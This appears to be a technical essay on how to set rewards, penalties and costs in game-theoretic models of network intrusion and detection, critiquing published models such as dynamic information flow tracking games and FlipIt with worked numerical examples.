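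Rewarding the attacker for each machine held at each step wrongly treats all holding time as equally valuable. With one point per machine per step, holding one machine for 100 steps is worth the same as holding 100 machines for one step. An intruder who copies a secret design in the first hour and leaves would receive almost no reward, though the company has permanently lost the design's secrecy. The general model allows a larger reward for machines with sensitive data, but the attacker would still receive it at every step, as if stealing the same file repeatedly.

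Lanier and Vorobeychik add another reward while training the attacker's learning algorithm. If φ_t is the fraction of machines compromised at time t, the attacker receives a small weight multiplied by γφ_t − φ_{t−1}, where γ is the discount factor that makes later payoffs count for less. This gives the algorithm quick feedback on whether an action helped. Over a long game, the discounted sum of these rewards reduces to a term that depends only on the starting position, so the attacker can't gain in the long run by choosing a strategy for their sake. A bonus for each new compromise, with no deduction for losing a machine, would reward the attacker for letting machines go and taking them again.

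### FlipIt: payment for time in control

The attacker and defender in van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, compete for a single resource, such as a password, a server or an entire network. Either can take control at any time by making a move, which costs something. Neither knows who is in control until they move themselves. A player's payoff is

fraction of time in control − move cost × moves per unit of time.

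In the introductory example, a move costs the equivalent of one second of control, so seconds of control are a natural common unit for all the payoffs. The stage rewards have no such unit.

Suppose a move costs the defender the equivalent of 1 second of control and the attacker 1.5 seconds, and each plays at regular intervals from a random starting time. At equilibrium, the defender moves every 3 seconds and the attacker every 4.5. The attacker controls the resource a third of the time, but its moves cost as much as that control is worth, so its net payoff is 0. The defender controls the resource two thirds of the time, and its net payoff is 1/3.

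If the defender moves more often than every 3 seconds, the attacker does best to drop out. Between two of the defender's moves, the attacker can hold the resource for at most half the interval on average. That is less than 1.5 seconds, which doesn't cover the cost of a move. This deters the attacker without any penalty for detection. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that defenders should keep the cost of their own moves low, for example by running servers as virtual machines that they can quickly rebuild from a clean copy.

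FlipIt models a long contest in which intruders return after each clean-up. The flow tracking game can't represent this because it ends when the attacker is detected. But in FlipIt, a defender who regains control recovers everything, which is realistic for a server but not for documents the intruder has already copied from it. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore recommend the game for attackers who want persistent control rather than a one-time mission. In Farhang and Grossklags's *FlipLeakage*, the defender still chooses when to make a costly recovery move, but can't undo earlier leaks and may only partly remove the attacker's foothold.

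FlipIt also has no stages. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) describes it as essentially a timing game, restricted to one node that a player takes over instantly. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest that a more realistic model could treat each stage leading to a takeover as its own small FlipIt game. *A Generic Metaheuristic Approach to Sequential Security Games* (2019) uses a graph version as a test case, which is closer to CyGym. Each player tries to take one node per round, and after every round collects a reward for each node they hold. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which studies attacks involving insiders, still builds on the periodic game with separate move costs for the two sides.

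### What quitting is worth

These designs also make different assumptions about what the attacker can lose, some of which are easy to miss:

| Design | Effect of detection or clean-up on the attacker | Payoff for doing nothing | Cost of each move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moothedath and colleagues | Loses 2,000, game over | 0 if they quit before the first target | None |
| Lye and Wing | Loses access, can try again | Usually 0 per step | Mostly none |
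| Lanier and Vorobeychik | Loses the machine, can try again | Income from machines already held | Possible in the model, none listed for the experiments |
| van Dijk and colleagues | Loses control, can try again | 0 if they never move | Yes, even if the move achieves nothing |

In Moothedath and colleagues' game, both sides get 0 from the attack itself if the attacker gives up before completing any stage. An attacker who gives up later keeps the rewards earned so far. Zero is a sensible starting point, but it leaves out what the attacker could have gained elsewhere and any punishment for failure.

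If quitting is worth q instead, the break-even probability for a single stage becomes (R − q) / (R + P). A criminal who could make 50 by attacking a different company would tolerate a 2.4% risk in the first stage, half the original figure. The break-even risk for the last stage alone would fall only slightly, from 37.5% to 35.9%. An intelligence officer who would suffer for quitting with nothing might value quitting at −100, and would then accept a 9.5% risk in the first stage. Outside options matter most in the early stages, where the rewards are small, which is another reason to treat the early break-even figures as rough.

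CyGym shows that the payoff for inaction can be far from zero. At the start of the Volt Typhoon experiments, the attacker already has 40% of the active machines and owns five more devices permanently. An attacker who does nothing against the equilibrium defender still scores 971 on average, almost three quarters of the equilibrium attacker's 1,328. In a second experiment, where the attacker may have an exploit unknown to the defender, the inactive attacker scores 240 and the equilibrium attacker 612. The gain from acting is therefore similar in the two experiments, 357 and 372, even though the equilibrium attacker's total is more than twice as high in the first.

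### Whether the attacker pays for each move

The flow tracking game subtracts nothing from the attacker's payoff for moving from one node to the next. A route through 20 files is therefore as good as a route through two if the risk of detection is the same, and the attacker will take any detour that lowers the risk even slightly. In a real intrusion, a detour takes time and skill, and may require an exploit that the attacker would prefer to save.

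A small monitoring game in the lecture slides *Science of Security and Game Theory* separates two losses that a single penalty can combine. The attacker loses c_a by launching an attack, whether or not it succeeds, and a further c_f if it fails because the administrator was monitoring. If the asset is worth w to the attacker, the attacker breaks even when the probability of monitoring is (w − c_a) / (w + c_f). This has the same form as the formula for quitting, since losing 50 by attacking affects the decision in the same way as gaining 50 by staying out.

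A detection penalty deters attackers only if they expect a real chance of being caught, whereas a launch cost applies even if the defender never looks for intrusions. If the first stage costs the attacker more than 100, nobody would attempt it for its own reward. Defenders can raise that cost by fixing known flaws. A model without move costs can represent those fixes only by removing edges from the graph.

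### Early and late detection

With a single detection penalty, the attacker loses as much when the defender blocks a phishing attempt as when the defender uncovers the whole operation. Late detection often seems worse for the attacker because the defender may by then have seen the malicious program, the backdoor and the server that received the data. The attacker may have to replace all of them before the next campaign. But an attacker who enters through a rare software flaw may lose their most valuable tool if detected at the first step.

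A modeller can give each stage its own penalty. If detection during exfiltration carried a penalty of 4,000 instead of 2,000, the break-even risk for that stage alone would fall from 37.5% to 23.1%, and the attacker would no longer accept so much more risk at the end than in earlier stages. The attacker's late-stage persistence in the earlier table therefore depends on both the flat penalty and the growing rewards.

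Some of the attacker's losses from detection need no penalty term. Detection ends the flow tracking game, so the attacker forgoes the remaining rewards, and the modeller shouldn't count them again in the 2,000 penalty. CyGym also represents the loss of a tool directly. Once the attacker has used a secret exploit, the defender knows of it and can take it into account, so the loss depends on how useful the exploit would still have been.

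For a state-backed group beyond the reach of the police, these practical losses may be most of the penalty. A penalty 20 times the reward for breaking in would then be hard to justify, unless exposure also had political consequences.

### When the stakes should not mirror each other

The mirror-image payoffs require the attacker and the defender to value outcomes in the same proportions. Exfiltration matters 12 times as much as the initial compromise to both sides, and detection matters 20 times as much. The attacker's gain need not equal the defender's loss in money, because the modeller can rescale each player's payoffs separately.

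The relative values of the stages can easily differ between attacker and defender. An intruder may use a company's server only as a stepping stone to another organisation, so the final stage is very valuable to the attacker but does the company little harm. Deleting the logs may be a minor convenience for an intruder who is leaving anyway, but the defender loses the means of finding out what happened. A modeller who suspects such a difference should set the attacker's rewards and the defender's losses separately, asking how much the attacker would give to bring about each outcome and how much the defender would give to prevent it.

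*Flip the Cloud* (2015), which adapts FlipIt to the control of a cloud service, lets the attacker and defender value control differently. The outcome then depends on each player's move cost relative to the value that player places on control. If control is worth something to the attacker but nothing to the defender, the attacker moves once and keeps the service forever.

The defender may also care about things that don't affect the attacker. When Lanier and Vorobeychik raised the value of a completed job from 0.1 to 10 and left the attacker's reward for holding a machine unchanged, the defender scanned for intruders less often, because scanning interrupts work. A model in which the defender's payoff is simply the negative of the attacker's would miss this effect.

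The detection reward of 2,000 is the hardest of the mirrored values to justify. Stopping an attack already spares the defender the losses from later stages, so a further reward makes sense only if detection brings some other benefit, such as evidence for a prosecution or knowledge of the attackers' methods. A defender who loses 800 in the first three stages and then detects the intruder during exfiltration ends up 1,200 ahead, ignoring monitoring costs, and is therefore better off than if nobody had attacked.

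Few companies would consider themselves better off after a nearly successful theft. Sahabandu uses smaller rewards in a game with two attackers, where detecting each one earns the defender as much as it would lose if that attacker succeeded, 100 for one and 200 for the other. The reward is in proportion to the threat, but the defender still gains from having been attacked. In CyGym, the defender earns 0.30 for cleaning a compromised machine but loses one point for each step the machine stays compromised, so it has little to gain from letting intruders in.

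## Pricing tagging, inspection and false alarms

In the game of Moothedath and colleagues, the defender has separate costs for tagging, inspection and security rules at each node. These costs are negative numbers in the paper, but are shown here as positive numbers for simplicity.

Tagging node i costs c₁B(i), and making it an inspection point costs c₂B(i), where B(i) is the node's average traffic and c₁ and c₂ are system-wide base costs. The defender can't tell malicious flows from harmless ones in advance, so it must process all the traffic at a node. A busy node therefore needs more memory for tags and more processing time for checks. A security rule r has the same cost, γ_r, wherever the defender applies it.

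In their experiments, Moothedath and colleagues set both base costs and the cost of every rule at 50, and measured traffic as a fraction of all flows. They assumed that traffic was uniform across nodes, which would make tagging cost about 1.67 at each of the 30 nodes. Real traffic is far from uniform. *Dynamic Information Flow Tracking for Detection of Advanced Persistent Threats* gives measured fractions for its own recording, the attack with stolen credentials. The command shell dash handled 16.7% of flows, and sudo, a program that runs commands with another user's privileges, handled 0.57%. Combining those fractions with the base cost of 50 gives:

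| | Busy node (dash) | Quiet node (sudo) |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 8.36 | 0.29 |
| Inspection | 8.36 | 0.29 |
| One security rule | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| Total | 66.72 | 50.57 |

Tagging and inspection cost 29 times as much at the busy node, but adding the flat charge for even a single rule makes the totals almost equal. A defender who applied all 30 rules at a node would pay 1,500 for them. In their analysis of single-stage attacks, Moothedath and colleagues charge a node only for rules about entry points from which an attack could reach it. A flat charge makes sense for writing and updating a rule, but the defender should then pay it once rather than at every node. Running the rule takes processing time for each flow, so that part of the cost should grow with traffic.

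Pricing tags by a node's own traffic could greatly understate the cost of tagging a low-traffic node that sends data to a high-traffic one, because tags spread to whatever receives the data.

Costs can also represent technical limits. Moothedath and colleagues note that tagging or inspection may be infeasible at an entry point and suggest reflecting this in the node's costs. The stochastic game instead forbids inspection at entry points, which is safer because a defender with enough at stake would accept even a very high cost.

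### Standing costs and per-use costs

A standing cost is one the defender bears to keep a measure in place, whether or not an attack passes it. Examples are the memory reserved for tags and the salary of an analyst on night duty. A per-use cost, such as processing time, arises each time the defender inspects a flow.

In the main payoff formula of Moothedath and colleagues, the costs of tagging, inspection and false alarms do not depend on the attacker's path. If the defender inspects at a node with probability 0.5, it pays half the node's inspection cost, even if the attacker never goes there. In the stochastic game, the defender instead pays each time it inspects a flow, including repeat inspections of the same flow.

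The difference can change the outcome of a game. The guard in the door example costs 4 on every night of duty. Suppose the guard charged 4 only on nights when somebody tried the door. The defender could then post a guard every night, and the attacker would stay away. The defender would pay nothing, and its expected payoff would rise from −3 to 0.

Few security measures incur costs only during an attack. An inspection point also checks harmless flows, which make up nearly all the traffic, so the total cost of inspection hardly depends on whether an attack is under way. In the game, it is much like a standing cost. A modeller who counts only the cost of inspecting the malicious flow leaves out most of the total and makes deterrence look almost free.

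### Two totals for the same defence

Moothedath and colleagues add up the defender's costs in two different ways. Their main formula covers every node in the graph:

Σ over all nodes i of [p_tag(i)·C(i) + p_inspect(i)·W(i) + Σ_r p_r(i)·γ_r],

where each p is the probability that the defender uses the measure, and C(i) and W(i) are the costs of tagging and inspecting at the node. In a proof about single-stage attacks, however, they count the costs only along the attacker's path, and average over the paths the attacker might choose.

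Suppose an attacker can reach the target through node A or node B. Tagging and inspection together cost 10 at A and 30 at B, and the defender always does both at each node. The two methods give these totals:

| Attacker's behaviour | Cost over all nodes | Cost along the attack path |
|---|---|---|
| Takes A 80% of the time, B 20% | 40 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 |
| Always takes A | 40 | 10 |
| Quits at the start | 40 | 0 |

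If the attacker always takes A, removing the defence at B saves 30 under the main formula and nothing under the one in the proof. The main formula, which sums over all nodes, is the better choice for measures that stay switched on. It also agrees with the minimum cut used to place inspection points, which is the set of nodes with the lowest total cost that blocks every route.

A comparison in *Dynamic Information Flow Tracking for Detection of Advanced Persistent Threats* shows how much results can depend on how payoffs and costs are counted. The defender gains 1 for catching the attacker and loses 1 for missing them. Inspecting at a node costs c times the node's share of traffic, and each inspection misses a malicious flow 20% of the time. Rules of thumb pick six inspection points, three of which (dash, a package-management tool and sudo) are on the recorded attack path. The game's solution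 picks two, of which only sudo is on the path.

If the three inspections fail independently, the list catches the attacker 99.2% of the time, against 80% for the game's solution. The expected payoffs before costs are 0.984 and 0.6. But the busy shell raises the list's inspection costs, and the paper reports that the game's solution does better once c is high enough. The published traffic shares imply that the two break even at a c of about 2.1 if the defender incurs the cost of all three inspections on the path, or 2.3 if it stops inspecting after a detection. Neither figure includes the cost of inspection points off the path, which a working system would also incur.

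The stochastic game defines the defender's payoff as an expected sum over the inspections performed, which is a sensible per-use cost. However, the paper's single-formula version of this payoff adds up inspection costs over every possible state without weighting each state by the probability of reaching it. When three flows occupy different nodes of a 17-node graph, each node appears in 720 of the possible arrangements, so the formula, read literally, would count that node's inspection cost 720 times. The original definition is the better one to use because it counts only the inspections performed.

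### Missed attacks and false alarms

In the 2018 game, inspection is always accurate. The stochastic game in *Dynamic Information Flow Tracking for Detection of Advanced Persistent Threats* (2020; journal version 2024) includes both false positives and false negatives. Several tagged flows move through the system at once, exactly one of which is malicious, and the defender can inspect at most one per turn.

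If the defender inspects the malicious flow, it catches the attacker with probability 1 − FN, where FN is the false-negative rate. If it misses the attack, the game continues and the defender may inspect the flow again later. If the defender inspects a harmless flow, it wrongly flags it as malicious with probability FP, the false-positive rate. This false alarm ends the game. The attacker receives the full reward for reaching the target and the defender suffers the full loss, however early in the attack the alarm occurs.

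The paper's reason is that a false alarm means the defender has blamed the wrong flow, so the malicious flow has escaped detection and the attacker will reach the target.

That conclusion doesn't follow for most organisations. An analyst may dismiss a false alarm within minutes, while inspections continue elsewhere. The attacker may have most of the path left and could still be caught or give up. The assumption is more reasonable for a small team that can pursue only one lead while a fast-moving gang finishes its work. It could also suit an automatic system that shuts down the wrong process and then stops looking.

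The paper is also inconsistent about what a false alarm costs the defender. Suppose the defender catches the attacker with probability 40% and raises a false alarm with probability 10%, and the attacker reaches the target in the remaining 50% of cases. With a detection reward and a loss of 1,000 each, and leaving out inspection costs, the defender's expected payoff could be:

- −100 under the list of payoffs for each ending, which gives the defender 0 for a false alarm.
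- −200 under the main payoff formula, which charges the full loss for a false alarm.
- −300 under a formula in the proofs, which counts the false alarm as a failure to detect the attacker and then charges for it again.

The main formula matches the authors' stated reason and counts each ending once, so a modeller who accepts their assumption should use it.

The game treats false negatives more realistically, since a missed attack continues. But it assumes that each inspection fails independently, so with a false-negative rate of 20%, two inspections would both miss the attack only 4% of the time. If the defender applies the same rule to the same behaviour, the second inspection will probably fail for the same reason as the first, so it adds little.

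The game also uses one pair of error rates for the whole system, although the paper explains that accuracy depends on the rule. Defenders can check accurately for buffer overflows (such as the overlong line of text that replaces a return address), but not for many attacks on web applications. Separate error rates for each rule would let the model favour accurate rules over those with low overhead. Later work uses learning algorithms for the separate problem of estimating unknown error rates.

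### Charging for each alarm

Instead of ending the game, a false alarm could cost the defender the time an analyst spends on it. Let b be the fraction of inspected flows that are malicious, L the loss that a detection prevents, a the cost of investigating a false alarm, and k the cost of the inspection itself. Inspecting a flow is worthwhile on average if

b(1 − FN)L > (1 − b)·FP·a + k.

The result depends heavily on b, which is usually tiny. As an illustration, suppose one flow in a million is malicious and the attack would cost the company 1,000 hours of work. Inspection misses 20% of malicious flows, and an analyst needs 20 minutes to dismiss a false alarm. Inspecting a million flows then saves 800 hours on average. The analysts' time depends on the false-positive rate:

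| False-positive rate | False alarms | Analyst hours | Hours saved by detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 3,333 | 800 |
| 0.24% | 2,400 | 800 | 800 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 333 | 800 |

An inspector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless flows would cost the company four times what it saves. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, inspection saves more than it costs if machine costs stay below 467 hours, even though only about one alarm in 1,250 is genuine.

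This problem is hard to see in the stochastic game because the game follows very few flows. One experiment uses three tagged flows, one of them malicious, so a defender who inspects a flow at random has a one in three chance of picking the malicious one. The game is also short because an attack path visits each node at most once, which limits a 17-node graph to 17 inspections. Even if all 17 were of harmless flows, a false-positive rate of 1% would produce at least one false alarm only 16% of the time.

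In a longer game, the rule that the attacker wins after a false alarm would soon matter more than anything else. After 69 inspections of harmless flows, the chance of at least one false alarm reaches 50%. The defender would therefore have a strong reason to stop inspecting, even with a tool accurate enough to be useful in practice.

A fixed price per alarm doesn't account for analysts' limited capacity. A team may spend 20 minutes on each of ten alarms a day, but a thousand would overwhelm it. Analysts would then start to skip alarms or dismiss genuine ones, which would raise the false-negative rate. The modeller could represent this with a price that rises with the number of alarms, or could limit the number directly.

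### A budget instead of a price

*Dynamic Information Flow Tracking Games for Simultaneous Detection of Multiple Attackers* (Sahabandu, Moothedath and colleagues, 2019) removes resource costs from the defender's payoff and limits the defender's memory instead. Several attackers of different ability are in the system at once, each with their own target. The defender has a different type of inspection for each attacker. Inspections for more capable attackers use more memory, and the amount needed also varies by node.

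At each step, the defender assigns a probability to every type of inspection of every tagged flow. The sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by the memory its inspection needs, must not exceed the limit, M. Within that limit, inspection subtracts nothing from the defender's payoff. Sahabandu and colleagues prove that this payoff always rises with more inspection, so the defender has no reason to leave useful memory idle. The game has no false alarms, but inspecting a harmless flow takes memory that the defender could have used on a malicious one.

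The researchers tested memory limits of 5, 6, 8 and 10 on a 30-node graph with two attackers. At each limit, the more capable attacker was more likely to succeed. They chose the memory requirements at random, with the constraint that inspections for the second attacker need more memory, so the limits don't correspond to real amounts of memory.

This limit applies to average memory use, calculated from the inspection probabilities, so it can allow inspections that need more memory than the machine has. Suppose M is 8, each inspection needs 8 units, and the defender decides independently whether to inspect each of two flows, with probability 0.5 each. The average use is 8 units, which the rule allows, but a quarter of the time the defender would inspect both flows and need 16. For a machine with only 8 units, the modeller would have to coordinate the two choices so that the defender never inspects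 both flows at once.

*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) avoids this difficulty by requiring every complete arrangement of sensors to stay within the limits, including each one that a randomising defender might choose. The defender decides where to place sensors, which type to use, and whether to process the data locally or on a shared server. Attackers choose routes to valuable targets through a network of corridors or links. The model has no attack stages, but the resource problem is similar.

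Three limits apply: a deployment budget, the server's capacity, and a cap on the probability of a false alarm. If sensor i raises a false alarm with probability f_i, independently of the others, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − f_n).

False alarms don't otherwise affect the defender's payoff. In the experiments, the weakest sensor detects about 30% of intrusions with a false-alarm probability of 0.15%, and the strongest detects about 76% with a false-alarm probability of 0.55%. Under a 5% cap, for example, a defender could use up to 34 of the weakest sensors or 9 of the strongest.

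Capping the false-alarm probability doesn't require an estimate of an alarm's cost, which helps when that cost is unknown. But it makes a defender indifferent between a probability of zero and a probability just below the cap. It also treats one false alarm the same as twenty, although twenty take far more of an analyst's time.

Finding the best arrangement of sensors within the limits is hard, so Lin and colleagues use an approximate method called RADAR. It starts with the strongest sensors everywhere, which may break the limits, and downgrades them one at a time. At each step it gives priority to the downgrade that most reduces the excess over the limits per unit of payoff lost. It then tries upgrading sensors and swapping them between locations. The defender therefore still trades resources against protection, but at a rate determined by the method rather than the modeller.

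In 3,500 test cases, RADAR found an optimal arrangement 47.3% of the time. It fell short of the best payoff by an average of 3.64% of the range between the best and worst payoffs, and by 48.36% at most. A simpler method that starts with no sensors and keeps adding the most useful one fell short by 42.85% on average. RADAR took about 0.33 milliseconds per case, compared with 19 milliseconds for checking every arrangement.

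These numbers measure how well the search works under given limits, and are only weak evidence of whether the limits are sensible. The tests raised and lowered each limit by 25%, but the study pools the results and doesn't report the original values, so a reader can't tell how much a stricter false-alarm cap would reduce protection.

A budget suits resources that the defender already has and can't easily use elsewhere, such as a machine's memory or a fixed team of analysts, while a cost suits resources that the defender can buy in varying amounts or put to other uses. A modeller can also use a budget model to estimate what a resource is worth, by changing the limit slightly and recomputing the defender's expected payoff. If one more unit of memory would raise that payoff by 40, the defender should be willing to pay up to 40 for it, and the modeller can compare this figure with the actual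 price.

### Estimating costs and spotting a wrong price

Moothedath and colleagues suggest estimating each node's share of traffic from the system log by dividing the number of events at the node by the total number of events in the recording. This is easy, but it gives a short message the same weight as a large file. If inspection time depends on the amount of data, the modeller should count bytes as well.

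The defender can't read the base cost from the log, but can measure it by running the same work with tagging off and then with tagging on at one node. Suppose a job that normally takes 60 minutes takes 66 when the defender tags the shell that handles 16.7% of flows. The 6 extra minutes imply a base cost of about 36 minutes, so the model would predict a delay of 12 seconds for tagging sudo. If a second test, with only sudo tagged, shows a delay of two minutes, the cost isn't proportional to traffic, and the modeller should add a fixed cost for each node. Tagging both nodes together would show whether their costs are additive.

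Costs and losses must also cover the same period. The published base cost of 50 has no stated period. If it covers a single day and attacks arrive once every 1,000 days, the defender pays for 1,000 days of monitoring per attack. Over that time, tagging and inspection would cost about 570 at the quiet node and about 16,700 at the busy node, excluding rules. Comparing one day's cost with the loss from a whole attack would understate the cost of monitoring by a factor of 1,000.

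Such an error can push the solution to an extreme. In a single-stage game where a successful attack costs the defender 1,200 and a detection earns it 2,000, the defender is 3,200 better off catching the attacker than letting the attack succeed. Moothedath and colleagues show that if the attacker goes ahead and defending costs less than this improvement, the defender does best to tag and inspect at every node in the minimum cut with certainty. If defending costs more, the defender does best to do nothing. The defender is willing to randomise only when the cost and the improvement are exactly equal on average across the attacker's routes.

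At the one-day price, the costs for both the busy and the quiet node are far below 3,200, so the defender would protect either. At the 1,000-day price, only the quiet node is still worth protecting. If attackers can quit, they leave when detection is certain, which gives the defender a reason to cut back, as in the door game.

A recommendation to defend everywhere or nowhere is therefore a reason to check the units, the time period and the rule charges. Such a recommendation may still be correct, since always inspecting a quiet program that every attacker must use could be worth the cost. The modeller can test the recommendation by varying the costs within a plausible range, as Moothedath and colleagues do by scaling theirs from a hundredth to ten times the original values. If it switches from full protection to none within that range, the defender needs to measure the costs more accurately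 before relying on it.

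## Adding up payoffs over every attack path

After setting the rewards, penalties and costs, the modeller combines them into an expected payoff for each player. An attack can follow many routes and stop at many points, so the modeller lists the ways it can end, works out both players' payoffs for each ending, and weights them by its probability.

### How an attack can end

In the game of Moothedath and colleagues, an attack with M stages has M + 2 possible endings. The attacker may quit before completing any stage, quit after any completed stage except the last (M − 1 endings), or complete them all. Otherwise, the defender catches the attacker somewhere along the way. With the published values, the six endings of the four-stage attack are worth the following, where K is the defender's monitoring cost:

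| Ending | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker quits before completing stage 1 | 0 | −K |
| Attacker quits after stage 1 | +100 | −100 − K |
| Attacker quits after stage 2 | +300 | −300 − K |
| Attacker quits after stage 3 | +800 | −800 − K |
| Attacker completes all four stages | +2,000 | −2,000 − K |
| Defender catches the attacker | −2,000 | +2,000 − K |

Moothedath and colleagues give the defender a payoff of 0 in the first case, but their main formula subtracts the monitoring cost K whatever the attacker does, so K belongs in every row.

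The last row has a single payoff for detection at any stage. But an attacker detected at stage 4 has already earned 800 from the first three stages. If the attacker keeps those earnings after detection, the payoff is −1,200 instead of −2,000, and the table needs a separate row for detection at each stage. It would then have 2M + 1 endings, or nine for this attack.

### From paths to probabilities

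The probability of each ending depends on the attacker's strategy, which determines how likely each path is, and the defender's strategy, which determines how likely the attacker is to get through that path undetected. The modeller calculates the probability of getting through by multiplying the probabilities of passing each node on the path.

Suppose the attacker has two routes through the first stage and takes each half the time. One route passes two inspection points that each catch the attacker 10% of the time, so the attacker gets through with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The other passes a single inspection point with a 15% chance of detection, so the probability is 0.85. Overall, the attacker survives the stage with probability 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.83, and the risk of detection is 17%. (A well-informed attacker would always take the safer route.)

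In their general analysis, Moothedath and colleagues calculate the chance of detection at a single node by multiplying the probability of tagging, the probability of inspection and the probabilities of all N security rules. The defender therefore catches the attacker at a node only if all 32 settings there are on at once. If each were on 90% of the time, the defender would catch the attacker there only 3.4% of the time.

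This is hard to justify, because failing to check a rule about one entry point shouldn't prevent the defender from noticing a breach of a rule about another. The paper's analysis of single-stage attacks is more sensible, because it multiplies only the probabilities for rules about entry points from which an attack could reach the node. The recorded attack has one entry point, so three settings matter. If each is at 90%, the chance of detection is 73%.

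The multiplication also assumes that the defender makes a fresh random choice each time the attack passes a node. Moothedath and colleagues raise the probability of passing a node to the power of the number of visits in one of their proofs. If the defender has a 17% chance of detecting the attack at Firefox on each visit, and the attack passes through it in stages 1 and 4, the attacker gets past it both times with probability 0.83² = 0.69.

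A real inspection point may instead stay on or off for weeks. An attacker who got through Firefox in stage 1 because inspection was off would then get through in stage 4 for the same reason, and the probability would be 0.83. The model therefore overstates the chance of catching an attacker who returns to the same node when the defender rarely changes the measures there.

### Two formulas for one payoff

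Moothedath and colleagues first write the attacker's expected payoff as a sum over stages:

Σ over stages j of [p_R(j)·β_j + p_T(j)·α].

Here β_j is the reward for stage j, α is the detection penalty (−2,000), p_R(j) is the probability that the attack reaches a stage j target, and p_T(j) is the probability that the defender catches the attacker in stage j. The defender's formula has the same form but uses the defender's own losses and detection reward, and it also subtracts the monitoring costs.

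Their other formula follows the attack from state to state. For each state, it gives the probability P_j that the attacker completes exactly j stages and then stops undetected, and the probability P_T that the defender catches the attacker. The expected payoff is

Σ over stages j of [P_j·(β_1 + … + β_j)] + P_T·α.

A *recursion* calculates the attacker's probability of success at each state from the probabilities at the states that can follow it. It begins at the end of the last stage, where the probability is 1, and works back to the start of the attack. For each possible next node, it multiplies the probability of success from that node by the probability that the attacker chooses it and the probability that the defender misses the attacker there. It then adds these products to get the probability of success at the current state.

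In the example with two routes, the probability of surviving the rest of the stage is 1 after the last inspection point on each route. On the first route, it is 0.9 just before the second inspection point and 0.81 just before the first. On the other route, it is 0.85 just before the only inspection point. Averaging 0.81 and 0.85 gives 0.83 at the entry point, as before. The recursion and the sum over paths agree because both multiply the same probabilities, but the recursion groups paths that pass through the same next node.

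Grouping greatly reduces the computation. The reduced graph of the initial compromise has 21 routes from the entry point to Firefox. If each of the other stages also had 21, there would be 21⁴ = 194,481 complete paths. The recursion as written has one equation for each of the half a trillion states. But a node's settings affect these probabilities only by determining whether the defender catches the attacker, so averaging over the settings leaves one equation for each node and stage, 120 in all.

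The printed state-by-state formula mistakenly puts the detection term inside the sum over stages. Read literally, it would apply the penalty four times for a single detection. The proof that follows it applies the penalty once, so the formula above does too.

### Whether a caught attacker keeps earlier rewards

Moothedath and colleagues state in a lemma that the two formulas give the same total, but this depends on what p_R(j) means. They define it as the probability that the attack will reach a stage j target. The natural reading includes attackers whom the defender catches later. Under this reading, which can be called the *keep rule*, those attackers keep the rewards they had already earned.

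The state-by-state formula gives rewards only to attackers who stop or finish "without getting detected by the defender". Under this *forfeit rule*, an attacker who completes three stages and is then detected gets −2,000 and no reward for those stages.

The proof of the lemma sets the sum of P_1, P_2, P_3 and P_4 equal to p_R(1), the probability of completing the first stage. Suppose the risk of detection is 17% in each stage and the attacker never quits voluntarily. Then P_1, P_2 and P_3 are zero, and P_4 is the probability of completing all four stages, 0.83⁴ = 0.475. The sum is therefore 0.475, but p_R(1) is 0.83. The difference of 0.355 is the probability that the attacker completes the first stage and the defender catches them later.

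The lemma is correct only if p_R(j) means the probability of reaching a stage j target *and never being caught afterwards*. With this definition, both formulas follow the forfeit rule.

Other parts of the paper support the same reading. The list of M + 2 endings has only one entry for detection and doesn't mention earlier rewards. In the analysis of the attacker's best reply, a caught attacker also receives only the penalty. However, a successful attacker in that analysis receives only the reward for the last stage completed, so finishing the attack would be worth 1,200 instead of 2,000. The analysis matches the state-by-state formula if "reward" means the running total. Read literally, it would reduce the highest detection risk per stage at which the attacker would start the attack and carry it through, from 15.9% to 11.1%.

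Sahabandu repeats the definition, the list of endings and the lemma in the 2023 dissertation, so the ambiguity remains. Sahabandu adds that if the defender detects the attack in one stage, the probability of detection in later stages is zero. The attacker therefore incurs the penalty at most once, but this doesn't show whether the attacker keeps rewards from earlier stages. Sahabandu also notes that the algorithm for solving the game relies on the lemma, so the published solution probably assumes that a detected attacker forfeits all rewards. A reader who programmed the first formula as it naturally reads would be solving a different game.

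### The attack at a 17% risk per stage

The four-stage attack shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Assume that the defender catches the attacker with probability 17% in each stage, independently of the other stages. Under the keep rule, the calculation starts at the last stage and works backwards, counting only payoffs still to come:

- Stage 4: 0.83 × 1,200 − 0.17 × 2,000 = 996 − 340 = 656.
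- Stage 3: 0.83 × (500 + 656) − 340 = 619.
- Stage 2: 0.83 × (200 + 619) − 340 = 340.
- Stage 1: 0.83 × (100 + 340) − 340 = 25.

The attacker expects about +25 from starting, which is better than 0 for staying out, so the model predicts an attack.

Under the forfeit rule, earlier rewards are still at risk, so the calculation has to follow the total for the whole attack. An attacker who completes everything has 2,000, and one whom the defender catches at any point has −2,000:

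- Stage 4: 0.83 × 2,000 − 0.17 × 2,000 = 1,320, against 800 for quitting now.
- Stage 3: 0.83 × 1,320 − 340 = 756, against 300.
- Stage 2: 0.83 × 756 − 340 = 287, against 100.
- Stage 1: 0.83 × 287 − 340 = −102, against 0.

The model predicts no attack because starting one has an expected payoff of about −102 for the attacker. The attacker would continue if already at any later stage.

Adding up the possible endings gives the same two figures:

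| Ending | Probability | Attacker keeps earlier rewards | Attacker forfeits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection in stage 1 | 17.0% | −2,000 | −2,000 |
| Detection in stage 2 | 14.1% | −1,900 | −2,000 |
| Detection in stage 3 | 11.7% | −1,700 | −2,000 |
| Detection in stage 4 | 9.7% | −1,200 | −2,000 |
| All four stages complete | 47.5% | +2,000 | +2,000 |
| Expected payoff | | +25 | −102 |

The difference of 127 is the expected value of the rewards that a caught attacker keeps: 14 from detection in stage 2, 35 from stage 3 and 78 from stage 4. An attacker who kept 80% of those rewards would roughly break even.

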